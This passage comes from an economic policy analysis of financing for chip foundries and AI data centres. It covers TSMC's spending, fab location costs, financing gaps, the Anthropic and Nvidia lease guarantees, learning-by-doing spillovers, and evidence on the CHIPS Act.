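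An established producer also pays less for its next generation than a newcomer would. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre lines to 3 nanometres, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company can reuse 85–90% of the tools. A newcomer has to buy all of them. McKinsey adds that the early producers of a generation charge high prices while it is new and later run fabs they have largely paid off, so a late entrant competes against companies with lower costs.

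Money is only part of the explanation. Samsung and Intel have spent heavily on fabs but still trailed TSMC in 3-nanometre foundry work in 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce, quoted by LaPedus.

### Customers have to come first

The gap between $9,300 and $15,600 per wafer is the main reason a foundry wants committed customers before it builds. It cannot count on finding them afterwards. TrendForce notes that companies finish most chip designs one to three years ahead, and they design for a particular foundry's process. IBS estimated that a large 2-nanometre chip could cost $725 million to design from scratch, though reusing earlier designs lowers the cost. Few customers would pay to redo much of that work just because another foundry had a half-empty fab.

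Customers want to see good yields before they commit to a new foundry, but the foundry needs those commitments before it can sensibly pay for the fab that would prove its yields. McKinsey calls the lack of long-term customer commitments a key barrier for some projects in Europe.

Terafab plans to sell its chips to its owners, SpaceX and Tesla, which would use them in robots, cars and data centres in space. It therefore does not need outside customers, but the fab would still be underused if those products sold badly. The companies forecast that they will need more than a terawatt of computing a year, but have not said when.

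### What TSMC is spending

TSMC had more orders than it could fill in 2026. Its capital expenditure rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025 (TrendForce, *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years*, 2026). It first budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026. In July it raised that budget to $60 billion to $64 billion (Chan, *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, 2026). In October it left the budget unchanged and raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

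With that growth, TSMC's sales would be about $176 billion, and the budget would equal about 35% of that, only slightly more than in 2025. TSMC is expanding very fast without straining its finances as some of the companies buying its chips are. On average, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected capital spending of $75 billion in 2027, while UBS expected $90 billion. TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a number.

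Spending on foundries takes years to increase chip output. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in January that the company's 2026 spending would contribute little to output that year and only marginally in 2027. So the company has to estimate now how many chips its customers will want around the end of the decade.

In July, TSMC also raised its investment pledge for the United States from $165 billion to $265 billion, more than the nearly $240 billion it spent on new capacity worldwide in the previous ten years. It had planned six fabs in Arizona and said it would probably build four more. That averages $26.5 billion per fab, but the company also plans a packaging plant and a research centre there. One fab has been producing in volume since late 2024, and TSMC expects the second to start in the third quarter of 2027. The pledge reflects trade policy as well as demand, because Taiwan promised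 the US government about $250 billion of investment, including TSMC's, in return for lower tariffs.

A Texas site would add to TSMC's Arizona sites. TSMC said in October that it was exploring investments in Texas and was open to working with Terafab, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The Brazos County application, which followed in November, describes construction from 2027 to 2031 and slightly more than 2,000 jobs, but TSMC has not made a final decision and could expand in Arizona instead. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reports that the state comptroller had backed the tax break by 2 December and that the local school district would hold a hearing on 10 December.

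### What location adds to the cost

McKinsey compares the cost of the same fab in Taiwan, mainland China, the United States and Germany. It models a plant that makes 400,000 wafers a year with a 28-nanometre process. That process is several generations behind the leading edge, so the dollar figures do not apply to a 2-nanometre fab.

| | Taiwan | Mainland China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
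| Months from start of construction to first output | 12–16 | 12–16 | over 24 | over 24 |
| Power price compared with Taiwan | – | 20% lower | 40% lower | 30% higher |
| Labour compared with Taiwan | – | Slightly lower pay, lower output per hour | Higher pay, lower output per hour | Higher pay, lower output per hour |

Without subsidies, a wafer from the German fab costs about $4,000 over the life of the project, around $1,000 more than one made in Taiwan. McKinsey finds that support worth about half of the investment would cut the cost to $3,000. Labour accounts for more than 35% of the gap with Taiwan, and energy and utilities for about 10%. Construction accounts for 30–40%, since building the plant, excluding equipment, costs at least twice as much in Europe or the United States as in Taiwan.

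Labour accounts for about half of the cost gap between the United States and Taiwan, mostly because American wages are higher. McKinsey estimates that the gap would be 15% bigger without cheap American electricity. Pay is slightly lower in mainland China than in Taiwan, but Taiwanese workers produce about 30% more per hour, so labour costs less per unit of output in Taiwan. Advanced chips also reportedly sell for 25–30% less in mainland China than identical chips do elsewhere, which reduces Chinese fabs' revenue.

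Equipment and materials cost about the same everywhere. Equipment for a 2-nanometre fab costs far more, so the percentage cost gap between countries is probably smaller. Delays are likely to cost more, because they hold up a bigger investment and shorten the period when the newest chips earn the highest prices.

### How a foundry differs from a data centre

A company can build a large data centre in 18 to 36 months if it can get the power. TSMC's Texas plant would start production in 2031, about four years after construction began. At a 9% return, each $10 billion that sits idle for a year costs investors $900 million. TSMC limits this cost by buying the tools late, with most of the $14 billion budgeted for 2030. It still has to forecast demand much further ahead than a company ordering GPUs.

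Fabs last longer than servers, which cloud companies write off over about five or six years. A chipmaker can reuse many of its tools for the next process or keep making older chips with them. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden whose products will include 28-nanometre chips, a generation that was new in the early 2010s. If the fab in IBS's estimate ran for ten years at full output, its purchase price would come to about $4,700 per wafer, half the five-year figure. The owner still needs the fab to do well in its early years, when its chips sell for the most.

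A GPU is easier to pass on to a new user than a fab. GPUs lose value quickly, but they are standard products that many companies can install or rent. A leading-edge fab has perhaps three possible operators, and each would have to adapt it to its own process. In the estimates behind Terafab's tax application, the taxable value of one phase falls from $13.5 billion in 2032 to $6.1 billion in 2036 and $3.9 billion in 2048. These are the applicant's projections for property tax, and a forced sale could bring in much less. TSMC's talks with Terafab suggest that a finished fab can be valuable to the right company, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant it used.

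For a government considering funding a data centre or a foundry, the biggest difference is probably that a foundry depends more on skill. Running a large data centre takes expertise, but the owner can buy complete racks from Nvidia's suppliers and hire a contractor to install them. Nobody sells a finished, high-yield 2-nanometre process in the same way. BCG found that established chipmakers with experienced staff and partners build faster and more cheaply than newcomers, but lose some of this advantage when they build their first major plant in a new region. A newcomer could buy the same machines as TSMC and still spend years making too few working chips to cover the machines' cost.

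## What private investors can finance, and at what price

Private investors often finance very expensive projects when they expect to get their money back with a return, so the price of a data centre or a fab isn't in itself a reason for public money. A government has a better reason to step in when good projects can't raise money privately. The case for stepping in therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "financing gap".

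### What counts as a financing gap

The loosest way to measure a financing gap is to estimate what an industry "needs" and subtract what investors will probably provide. The result can include projects that investors reject because they would never earn back their cost. For example, if private investors were likely to provide $4 trillion of McKinsey's $5.2 trillion estimate for AI data centres, the gap would be $1.2 trillion, whether or not the unfunded data centres would be profitable.

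On a stricter definition, a project has a financing gap if it would earn enough to repay well-informed investors, with a return that makes up for the risk, and still cannot raise the money. It earns enough if

C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ ≥ K

Here K is the project's cost, C₁ to Cₙ are its expected yearly income after running costs, and r is the yearly return investors require for that much risk. The gap is the part of K that the project still can't raise. Even a severe shortage of money is not a capital market failure if the project fails this test.

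Riskier projects should pay higher interest rates. As an invented example, suppose a lender puts $10 billion into a data centre for one year, with a 10% chance that the tenant goes bankrupt and the lender recovers only half. To earn 6% on average, the lender has to charge about 12.2% interest, because 0.9 × $11.22 billion + 0.1 × $5 billion = $10.6 billion. If the project can't afford 12.2%, it isn't worth the risk. A government that lent at 6% would earn about 0.4% on average.

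Capital markets sometimes fail. Lenders may be unable to tell sound borrowers from reckless ones. Charging everyone more interest tends to drive away the sound borrowers, so lenders may refuse to lend at any interest rate. A loan can also exceed the limits that lenders set on their exposure to one company.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a borrower has been refused money or just dislikes the price. NVIDIA argues in a blog post that many AI companies lack financing "at the scale or cost required to build quickly". If these companies cannot raise enough at any price, that could be a financing gap, but a high price could simply reflect the risk.

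### Where the money comes from

The big technology companies first used their own profits, which managers can spend without asking a lender. When profits run short, they can sell bonds. The whole company owes the money, so buyers of Amazon's bonds don't have to study each of its data centres. In June 2026, Amazon sold Canadian-dollar bonds worth the equivalent of $10 billion, reportedly the largest bond sale of its kind, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*.

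Technology companies can also rent data centres that someone else builds. The developer borrows the money, and the technology company's promise to pay rent reassures the developer's lenders. A lease that hasn't started yet does not appear as a debt on the tenant's balance sheet. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the rating agency Moody's had counted about $662 billion of such leases at the largest technology companies. Bloomberg's October total was $1.3 trillion, but the two counts may not cover exactly the same leases.

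Many of these deals use a special-purpose company, set up only to own one site or one batch of chips. It borrows to buy the asset, rents it out and pays its lenders from the rent. If the rent stops, the lenders can seize the asset, but they usually can't claim money from the company that set up the deal, so they care about who the tenant is, how long the lease lasts and what the asset would sell for. A long lease with Alphabet is much better security than a lease with a young AI lab.

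The lender may be a bank or a private credit fund. In private credit, investment firms lend directly, without a public bond sale, using money from insurers, pension funds and other clients. They can agree to unusual terms, such as paying out a loan in stages over several years. But the debt can be harder to sell than public bonds, and outsiders learn less about it.

Chip suppliers also provide finance, most simply by letting customers pay later. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, calculates that Nvidia's customers took 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion. At Nvidia's sales of $96 billion a quarter, the 15 extra days amount to about $16 billion of credit. He also counts $101 billion of shares that Nvidia holds in AI start-ups and GPU rental companies that buy its chips.

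### Anthropic's $35 billion chip lease

A deal from June 2026 combined most of these methods. The AI lab Anthropic wanted about a gigawatt of computing based on Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps design and supplies in complete racks. Anthropic leases the racks from a special-purpose company set up by a subsidiary of the investment firm Apollo. Apollo led the financing with fellow investment firm Blackstone and several banks, and called it the largest private financing ever (Apollo, 2026). The racks go to sites run by Fluidstack, a British company that rents out AI computing, according to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026).

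The special-purpose company raised some equity and three layers of debt, which The Paypers lists from a *Financial Times* report.

| Debt | $ billion | Interest | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes for banks | 6 | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| Senior notes for other investors | 24 | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior debt | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's quarterly filing is the best guide to what it promised. The filing does not name the customer, but the date and terms match the Anthropic deal. Broadcom disclosed that it backs the customer's lease payments over five-year terms, up to $29 billion. Its exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as the customer pays. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold to reduce its loss. The Paypers describes the promise as cover for interest payments, while Capacity describes it as cover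 for any shortfall if Anthropic defaults and the chips sell for too little.

If Anthropic stopped paying, the shareholders of the special-purpose company and the junior lenders would lose money first. Broadcom's shareholders would be next. The $29 billion is nearly three times the cash Broadcom's operations generated in the quarter before the deal. The senior lenders would be at serious risk only if Broadcom also failed to pay or the losses exceeded Broadcom's limit.

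Some of these lenders are investing other people's savings. Apollo put its own capital into the deal alongside the funds it manages, and it owns Athene, which sells retirement products. The debt's holders will also change, as Benzinga (2026) reported that investors would be able to trade roughly $15 billion of it by early 2027.

Broadcom's backing made the loan cheaper, but by less than the table suggests. The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the holders of the $24 billion of notes, which would come to $660 million a year on that amount. But they would charge more even with a guarantee, because they are repaid after the senior lenders.

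The deal is also mixed evidence for a financing gap. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, and they did so without an early look at the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing. They might not have lent the whole sum on those terms. But Broadcom, which had a strong interest in selling the chips, guaranteed the rest, so no government guarantee was needed.

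### What a higher interest rate does to the yearly payment

If US Treasuries yielded 4% at the time (an assumption), the average rate on Anthropic's deal would be about 6%. The capital recovery factor gives the equal yearly payment that would repay $35 billion at different rates:

| | Repaid over 5 years | Repaid over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% interest | $8.3 billion a year | $13.1 billion a year |
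| 10% interest | $9.2 billion a year | $14.1 billion a year |

Raising the rate from 6% to 10% adds about $0.9 billion a year to payments on the five-year loan. Shortening the 10% loan from five years to three adds $4.8 billion a year. Total payments fall from $46 billion to $42 billion, but the borrower has to earn the money from the chips much sooner. Lenders who doubt that today's chips will find well-paying customers in year four can therefore make a project impossible, even at a modest interest rate, by insisting on repayment within three years.

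The example treats the whole $35 billion as short-lived equipment. That is reasonable for a lease of racks, but it overstates the early payments on a complete data centre, because the building lasts longer. If the owner spent $12 billion on the facility and repaid that over 14 years, and repaid the other $23 billion in three, the yearly payment at 10% would start at $10.9 billion instead of $14.1 billion. The example also assumes that the borrower receives all the money on the first day, while Anthropic's lenders pay it out over several years.

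### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia has made a bigger promise than Broadcom's, covering buildings and power instead of chips. OpenAI plans to lease data centres for 20 years at PORTS-Pike, an Ohio campus that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, on the terms. Nvidia guarantees obligations for about 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion, and the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres become ready, with the first phase due in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

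The limit is about $25 billion per gigawatt, twice what Epoch AI estimates for building and equipping such a facility without its computers. But the guarantee covers more than construction, since it is also tied to a long-term power contract and an agreement for transmission lines, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

Kress explained in November 2026 that Nvidia's guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way. If the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). Lenders therefore can't rely on Nvidia to rescue a project that stalls early.

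Nvidia earned about $65 billion in the quarter to October, so at current profits it could cover the full $105 billion in less than half a year. But OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI computing collapsed, when Nvidia's chip sales would also be falling and its other customers might default. Broadcom faces the same problem with Anthropic. A government or a bank whose income doesn't depend on AI would be a safer guarantor, though it would know less about the chips.

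### What is binding in the $500 billion pool

On 10 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, which Nvidia's customers would use to get its systems. The companies had signed memorandums of understanding, and the arrangements were "subject to execution of the final agreements". Nvidia's quarterly results statement later that month included a similar caveat.

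None of the six firms had made a binding commitment to provide a share of the $500 billion. NVIDIA's blog post describes the figure as what the new financing platforms are designed to raise over time, not as a single fund. Each firm will decide case by case whether a customer qualifies. The firms may also count deals they would have done anyway. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that many deals already in progress would count. *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (Dina, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, reports that even people familiar with the talks could not say whether any of the money was new.

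The deals would work much like Anthropic's. Special-purpose companies would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time, buy Nvidia systems and lease them to customers. The investment firms would pass much of the debt on to insurers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026). A state fund could therefore end up lending to AI data centres it did not choose.

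In some deals, Nvidia may promise to cover part of the loss, up to 25% of the financing, if the used chips are worth less than expected. If it did so for the whole $500 billion, it could owe up to $125 billion. Lenders would carry the rest of the risk, which is why Fortune (2026) described the plan in August as a way to keep Nvidia's exposure limited and off its balance sheet.

NVIDIA cites rental prices to argue that its chips are good collateral. The hourly price of a one-year rental of an H100, a GPU launched in 2022, rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. This is good evidence that older chips don't quickly become worthless, but the price rose during a severe shortage, and a lender would need to sell the chips in very different conditions. If Anthropic or OpenAI defaulted because AI had become unprofitable, other labs probably wouldn't pay close to the old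 price for their chips.

Felix Wang of Hedgeye, an investment research firm, told Brush and colleagues that the plan in effect makes Nvidia's products cheaper without cutting their price. He also thinks it makes demand for them more sensitive to credit conditions. It seems reasonable to treat the $500 billion as a sign of interest from large investors, and to count the money only as they sign each deal.

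### Is private money running out?

Some companies are spending more cash than they generate. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, both had negative free cash flow by October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's figures. Oracle expects its free cash flow to stay negative until 2028 and wants suppliers and customers to help with its upfront costs.

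When free cash flow was negative in 2026, investors were mostly willing to make up the difference. Alphabet set out to raise $85 billion by selling shares and had raised about $50 billion by the end of June. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors shortly before its chip lease. Even the junior lenders in that lease asked for 8.5%, which is expensive for a large company but far from a sign that lenders were unwilling.

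Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The commitments fall due over many years, and quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier. Still, Anthropic can probably meet them only if it keeps growing very fast, and many of the companies building data centres for it probably need that growth to meet their own commitments.

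Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that fears about AI spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, by $1 trillion at the end of October. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. Some investors had also turned down Anthropic's debt, but because its slow payout would reduce what they earned on the money they set aside.

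When the Anthropic deal closed, Won Kim of Broadcom said that demand for AI computing was growing faster than "traditional capital markets can accommodate". Broadcom had an interest in making this claim because it was promoting an alternative, but the scale of its plans makes the worry plausible. Its financing programme aims to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take about $700 billion at the price of the first deal.

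In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues, Bank of Italy economists writing in a personal capacity, estimated that new AI data centres could pay back their cost quickly at current prices and levels of use. They did not think the boom was hurting the economy, but they warned that short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand could create risks over the medium term. Owners have to replace their chips every few years, so they may need new loans just as lenders are losing confidence.

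In late 2026, data centres with a strong tenant or guarantor could still raise private money. Weaker borrowers were more vulnerable because they relied on the backing of a few chip companies, and Kress said in November that Nvidia was being careful about which companies it helped. If Nvidia turns down a borrower with poor prospects, the market is working as it should. In a credit panic, however, lenders might refuse sound projects as well as bad ones, and a real financing gap could open quickly.

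### Why foundries have fewer ways to borrow

A new foundry would find it much harder to copy Anthropic's deal, because it has neither committed customers nor a plant that lenders could easily transfer to another company. It therefore has to borrow mainly against the finances of the company behind it. A company as profitable as TSMC can do this easily, but a newcomer needs rich owners who are willing to wait, as Terafab has in SpaceX and Tesla, or investors who expect to benefit from another supplier. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in Intel, and gains on them added to its profit in the quarter to January 2026, according to Fortune.

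A newcomer's failure to raise money doesn't prove that there is a financing gap. If its process would probably never reach a good yield, investors are right to stay away. A gap is more plausible if the fab would pay for itself once several customers committed, but none will commit first. Investors can't easily tell these cases apart, because nobody can measure a fab's yield before it is built.

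## The case for public money, premise by premise

The argument for subsidising foundries and data centres usually has four premises:

1. The investment benefits people who don't pay for it.
2. Private firms therefore build too little, or build in the wrong place.
3. Public money changes what they build.
4. The gain is bigger than the cost.

The case for public money needs all four premises to hold. A fab might do a country a lot of good, for example, but the government would waste its grant if the company was going to build the fab anyway. The case is fairly strong for some foundries, because a chip shortage would hurt many people who never bought anything from a foundry. It is much weaker for data centres, which private companies were building in 2026 about as fast as they could get chips and power.

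Governments tend to give broader reasons. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) records the stated goals of 58 semiconductor policies announced between 2010 and 2022. Economic growth or development appears in 38 of them and international competitiveness in 23, but resilience in only ten and national security in six. Growth alone is a poor reason for a subsidy, because a profitable plant would add to growth without the subsidy.

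### Learning that spreads to other firms

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost that comes with production experience. In chipmaking, it comes mostly from rising yields. A foundry that keeps everything it learns has good reason to pay for that learning, for instance by selling cheaply at first to build volume. If its rivals also learn from its work, it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably produce too little.

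Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, looked for such spillovers among 32 makers of DRAM, the standard computer memory chip. They had quarterly prices and shipments for seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992, but no cost data. They inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share, using a standard model of competition between a few large firms. They measured a firm's experience as:

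E = own output + α × output of other firms at home + γ × output of firms abroad

Each output is the total produced so far, and unit cost is proportional to E^β, where β is negative. When E doubles, unit cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^β, the learning rate, which averaged about 20%. The estimated weights on other firms' output, α and γ, averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a company learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself.

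Suppose a company has made 100 million chips and its rivals have made 500 million. With both weights at 0.3, its experience is 100 + 0.3 × 500 = 250. Another 100 million chips from its own fab would cut its unit cost by about 10%, while 100 million from a rival's fab would cut it by about 4%. The producer keeps most of the reward for extra production, which weakens the case for a subsidy but doesn't remove it.

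Chipmakers learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, which is a bigger problem for national subsidies because a government that subsidises its own chipmakers also helps foreign ones learn. This supports increasing chip production worldwide, but gives little support for moving it to any particular country. Irwin and Klenow's first estimates of the domestic and foreign spillovers were also very imprecise, and they got more precise ones only by simplifying their model of how costs fall. Some of the spillover may not be free, because firms pay for knowledge when they hire a rival's engineers or set up a joint venture.

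Goldberg and colleagues studied foundries more directly. They used about 17,000 survey responses from chip designers, covering the wafers they ordered between 2004 and 2019. The learning rate depends heavily on whose experience the model counts:

| Experience that lowers a foundry's cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Its own output of the same chip generation | 4.5% |
| Also its own output of other generations | 12.4% |
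| Also foreign output of the same generation | 22.3% |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%. A foundry learns about seven times as much from an extra wafer of its own as from an extra foreign wafer, but the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers as that foundry does.

The evidence for cross-border learning comes mainly from prices. Countries that adopted a chip generation late entered at lower prices than the leaders, and Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of the difference to knowledge gained from the leaders. They can't rule out that temporary subsidies to the latecomers produced the same pattern. The survey also gives only the country of each foundry, so the model treats each country as a single firm. It therefore can't show whether one American foundry learns from another, which matters to a government considering whether to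 fund a domestic cluster.

In the same model, Taiwanese prices would have been about 9% higher if foundries had ignored the future value of experience. TSMC seems to have been investing heavily in learning for its own benefit. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an older study of chip plants, gives a different reason for caution. It finds that yields rise through deliberate effort rather than automatically with volume, and that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process to another plant. A subsidy that fills a fab with orders may therefore not buy much learning unless it also pays for engineers to improve the process. The loss of knowledge between plants gives a country some reason to want process development at home as well as production.

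The learning argument is weaker still for data centres. Their owners buy the hardest-to-make equipment from suppliers, and an order for accelerators adds to TSMC's experience wherever the buyer installs them. AI research might produce ideas that other firms and universities can use without paying, which is a reason to fund research, including researchers' computing time. Funding a commercial data centre would be a very indirect way to do that.

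### Insurance against losing Taiwanese supply

Bown and Wang (2024) treat the risk of concentrating chip production in East Asia as separate from the usual concerns about market and technological leadership. A company that buys chips from TSMC considers what an interruption would cost its own business, but it has no reason to count the losses of a car buyer or a hospital that would also face shortages. If enough companies choose the same supplier, each for good reasons, the whole economy can end up more exposed to an interruption than anyone would have chosen.

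Private firms probably provide too little of this insurance, and this is the best reason for a government to care where foundries are. A private owner could make money from a spare fab by charging very high prices in a crisis, but governments might well cap those prices or take over the output. The fab would also first have to survive the quiet years, when it would have fewer wafers to spread its costs over.

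The insurance works only if the fab can operate without Taiwan. A plant in Texas that sends its wafers to Taiwan for packaging, or depends on masks made there, wouldn't help much if Taiwan were blockaded. The support may also have to last. Goldberg and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the benefits of reliable supply justify a permanent subsidy, whereas a subsidy meant to help a firm learn should end once it has learned.

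Data centres don't replace lost chip production, but they would keep running if chip supplies were cut off, so a country with plenty of accelerators would be partly protected for a few years. Private companies were already installing accelerators by the million. A government could buy more as a reserve, but this would be expensive because accelerators lose much of their earning power within a few years of purchase.

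### Coordination and military need

A new fab needs suppliers of chemicals, masks and packaging, but those suppliers may not want to build near a fab that might fail. The investments could all be profitable together even if none would be profitable alone. A government can help get them started by supporting several at once, or by promising to cover a company's losses if the others don't invest.

Companies can sometimes solve the coordination problem themselves. Terafab's owners plan to make logic chips and memory and package them on a single campus, and TSMC is big enough to give its suppliers reliable orders. A coordination failure is therefore most plausible for a newcomer, but a newcomer may also be struggling with low yields. The government, like private investors, then has trouble telling whether coordination is holding back a good project or the project itself is bad.

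Electricity is the hardest coordination problem for data centres, since a power line can take several times as long to build as the data centre itself. Planning and permits may help more than a grant. Private money can also help. For example, Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio supports a power contract and transmission lines.

The military argument is somewhat different because the state is the customer. If a defence ministry needs chips that a hostile country can't cut off or tamper with, it can pay extra for them. For ordinary computing, it can rent capacity and write its security requirements into the contract. But its chip orders are probably too small to fill a leading-edge fab, so it may also have to help pay for the fab itself. How much it should pay depends on what that security is worth, and could be far less than the full price of a fab.

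### What additionality means

Additionality is the investment that happens only because a government offered money:

additional investment = investment with support − investment without support

We can observe how much a company invests with public support, but not how much it would have invested without it. Suppose a company gets a $5 billion grant towards a $25 billion fab. The minister can announce $5 of investment for every public dollar. But if there was a 40% chance that the company would have built the fab without the grant, the expected additional investment is 0.6 × $25 billion = $15 billion, or $3 per public dollar. If the chance was 90%, the expected additional investment is $2.5 billion, half the size of the grant.

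The answer also depends on whose investment counts. A fab that moves from Germany to Texas is all new investment for Texas but adds nothing to the world's total. Such a move can still be worthwhile as insurance against losing supply from Taiwan, but probably not as a way to increase learning.

Evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without support. They can compare companies that narrowly won a grant with companies that narrowly missed one, or compare regions before and after a programme starts. They can also study a project's accounts from before the award to see whether it would have earned the required return unaided, although the company has a reason to make the project look as if it needs support. None of these methods works very well for leading-edge fabs, because there are so few of them that one unusual company can change the result.

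### Did the CHIPS Act change anything?

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, compared counties with quarterly employment data. Their method, difference in differences, works like this:

effect = change in jobs in chip counties − change in jobs in comparison counties

One version compares counties that already had semiconductor facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries, and finds about 110 extra chip jobs per affected county. The other compares counties with fabs, the main target of the money, with counties that had other semiconductor facilities, and finds about 180. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Generated Jobs in Affected Counties* (2026) counts 149 counties with earlier chip activity. At 110 jobs each, that comes to about 16,400, close to the study's own national estimate of 15,000 to 16,000 direct jobs. The study also estimates roughly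 15,000 to 30,000 more jobs in related sectors, but finds mixed evidence for any effect on total employment or GDP in the counties.

In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, Verhoogen concludes that companies weren't simply getting money for things they would have done anyway. The study partly supports this, but the conclusion is slightly stronger than the method allows. The effect began in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, over a year before the act became law and more than three years before the first large final award. Companies may well have hired in anticipation, but the worldwide chip shortage in 2021 also gave chipmakers a reason to hire that other high-tech employers didn't have. Comparing fabs with other chip facilities helps separate the two explanations, though the shortage probably affected fabs most.

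The comparison also can't show whether some of the workers came from chip plants or other employers elsewhere in the country. It gives an average for many counties, so it is weak evidence of whether any particular fab needed its grant. The data stop in early 2025, before many of the subsidised plants had opened. Dividing the act's $39 billion of manufacturing incentives by 16,000 jobs gives about $2.4 million per job, but that would be an unfair measure of plants still under construction.

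Jobs are a poor measure of the act's main purpose. Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* calls the job effects modest for the money, but points out that chipmaking uses a lot of capital and that many policymakers cared more about security and supply. A better test would count the advanced wafers the country could make if supply from Taiwan were cut off, and a fab with very few employees could do well on that test.

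Later projects are harder to judge because grants are not the only influence on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* reports that customer demand appeared to shape some projects' schedules. It also notes that the 35% investment tax credit is limited to projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026. A rush to break ground that December would show that the credit affects timing, but not that it leads to extra fabs. TSMC's possible plant in Brazos County, with construction planned from 2027, would apparently start too late to qualify. If TSMC built it without the credit, that would be some evidence that the company didn't need it, although tariff policy and a local tax break could also have influenced the decision.

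Public money probably adds little to data centre construction in the United States. The four largest technology companies planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, so a $2 billion subsidy for a $40 billion site is much more likely to affect where it is built than whether it is built. Shortages also limit what public money can add. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that data centre demand had pushed up prices for inputs such as memory chips. Until suppliers can expand, a state that buys more accelerators mostly takes them from another buyer. Public money could make more difference in a country that private investors have ignored, or for university researchers who can't afford commercial rents.

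### When a subsidy works and the country still loses

*Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) simulates competition between American and Japanese makers of 16K memory chips from 1978 to 1983. American firms had complained that Japan's market was effectively closed to them, and the simulation tested whether protection at home had helped Japanese firms become exporters.

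In their model, each firm chooses its capacity at the start, and its yield then rises with experience. A protected home market increases a firm's sales, which gives it more experience and lowers its costs, helping it sell abroad. They took the demand, transport and learning figures from other sources, including a 28% learning rate. They then adjusted the remaining numbers until the model, with six identical American firms and three identical Japanese firms, reproduced the actual prices and market shares. From this, they estimated that Japan's barriers were equivalent to a 26% tariff.

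| | Japan protected | Free trade | Both countries protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US price | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Average Japanese price | $1.47 | $1.37 | $2.19 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Protection therefore changed what firms built, because no Japanese firm would have entered without it. Yet Japan would have been about 6% better off under free trade, counting both the gains to its chip buyers and the profits of its chipmakers. Its buyers lost more from higher prices than its firms gained.

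The paper says its results should be treated very cautiously. It assumes that learning was strong and stayed within each firm, so the simulation can't test either point. To explain why so many firms survived, it also has to assume unusually gentle competition. Under the standard assumption, only about two firms could have broken even. It also looks at one generation of chips on its own, leaving out any advantage carried into the 64K generation, which Japan came to dominate. This omission may matter less than it seems, because Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over between DRAM generations, with an effect that was marginally significant in only two of seven. Goldberg and colleagues found much stronger carry-over among the foundries they studied, so a similar exercise for foundries should follow firms through several generations.

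### A subsidy race between two countries

Many governments already subsidise chipmaking. Goldberg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for wages and quality, foundries' costs were about 4% to 7% lower in Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore, Europe and the United States than in Taiwan, with China's gap similar to the others'. They interpret the gap as production subsidies, although it would also include the effect of anything else missing from the model.

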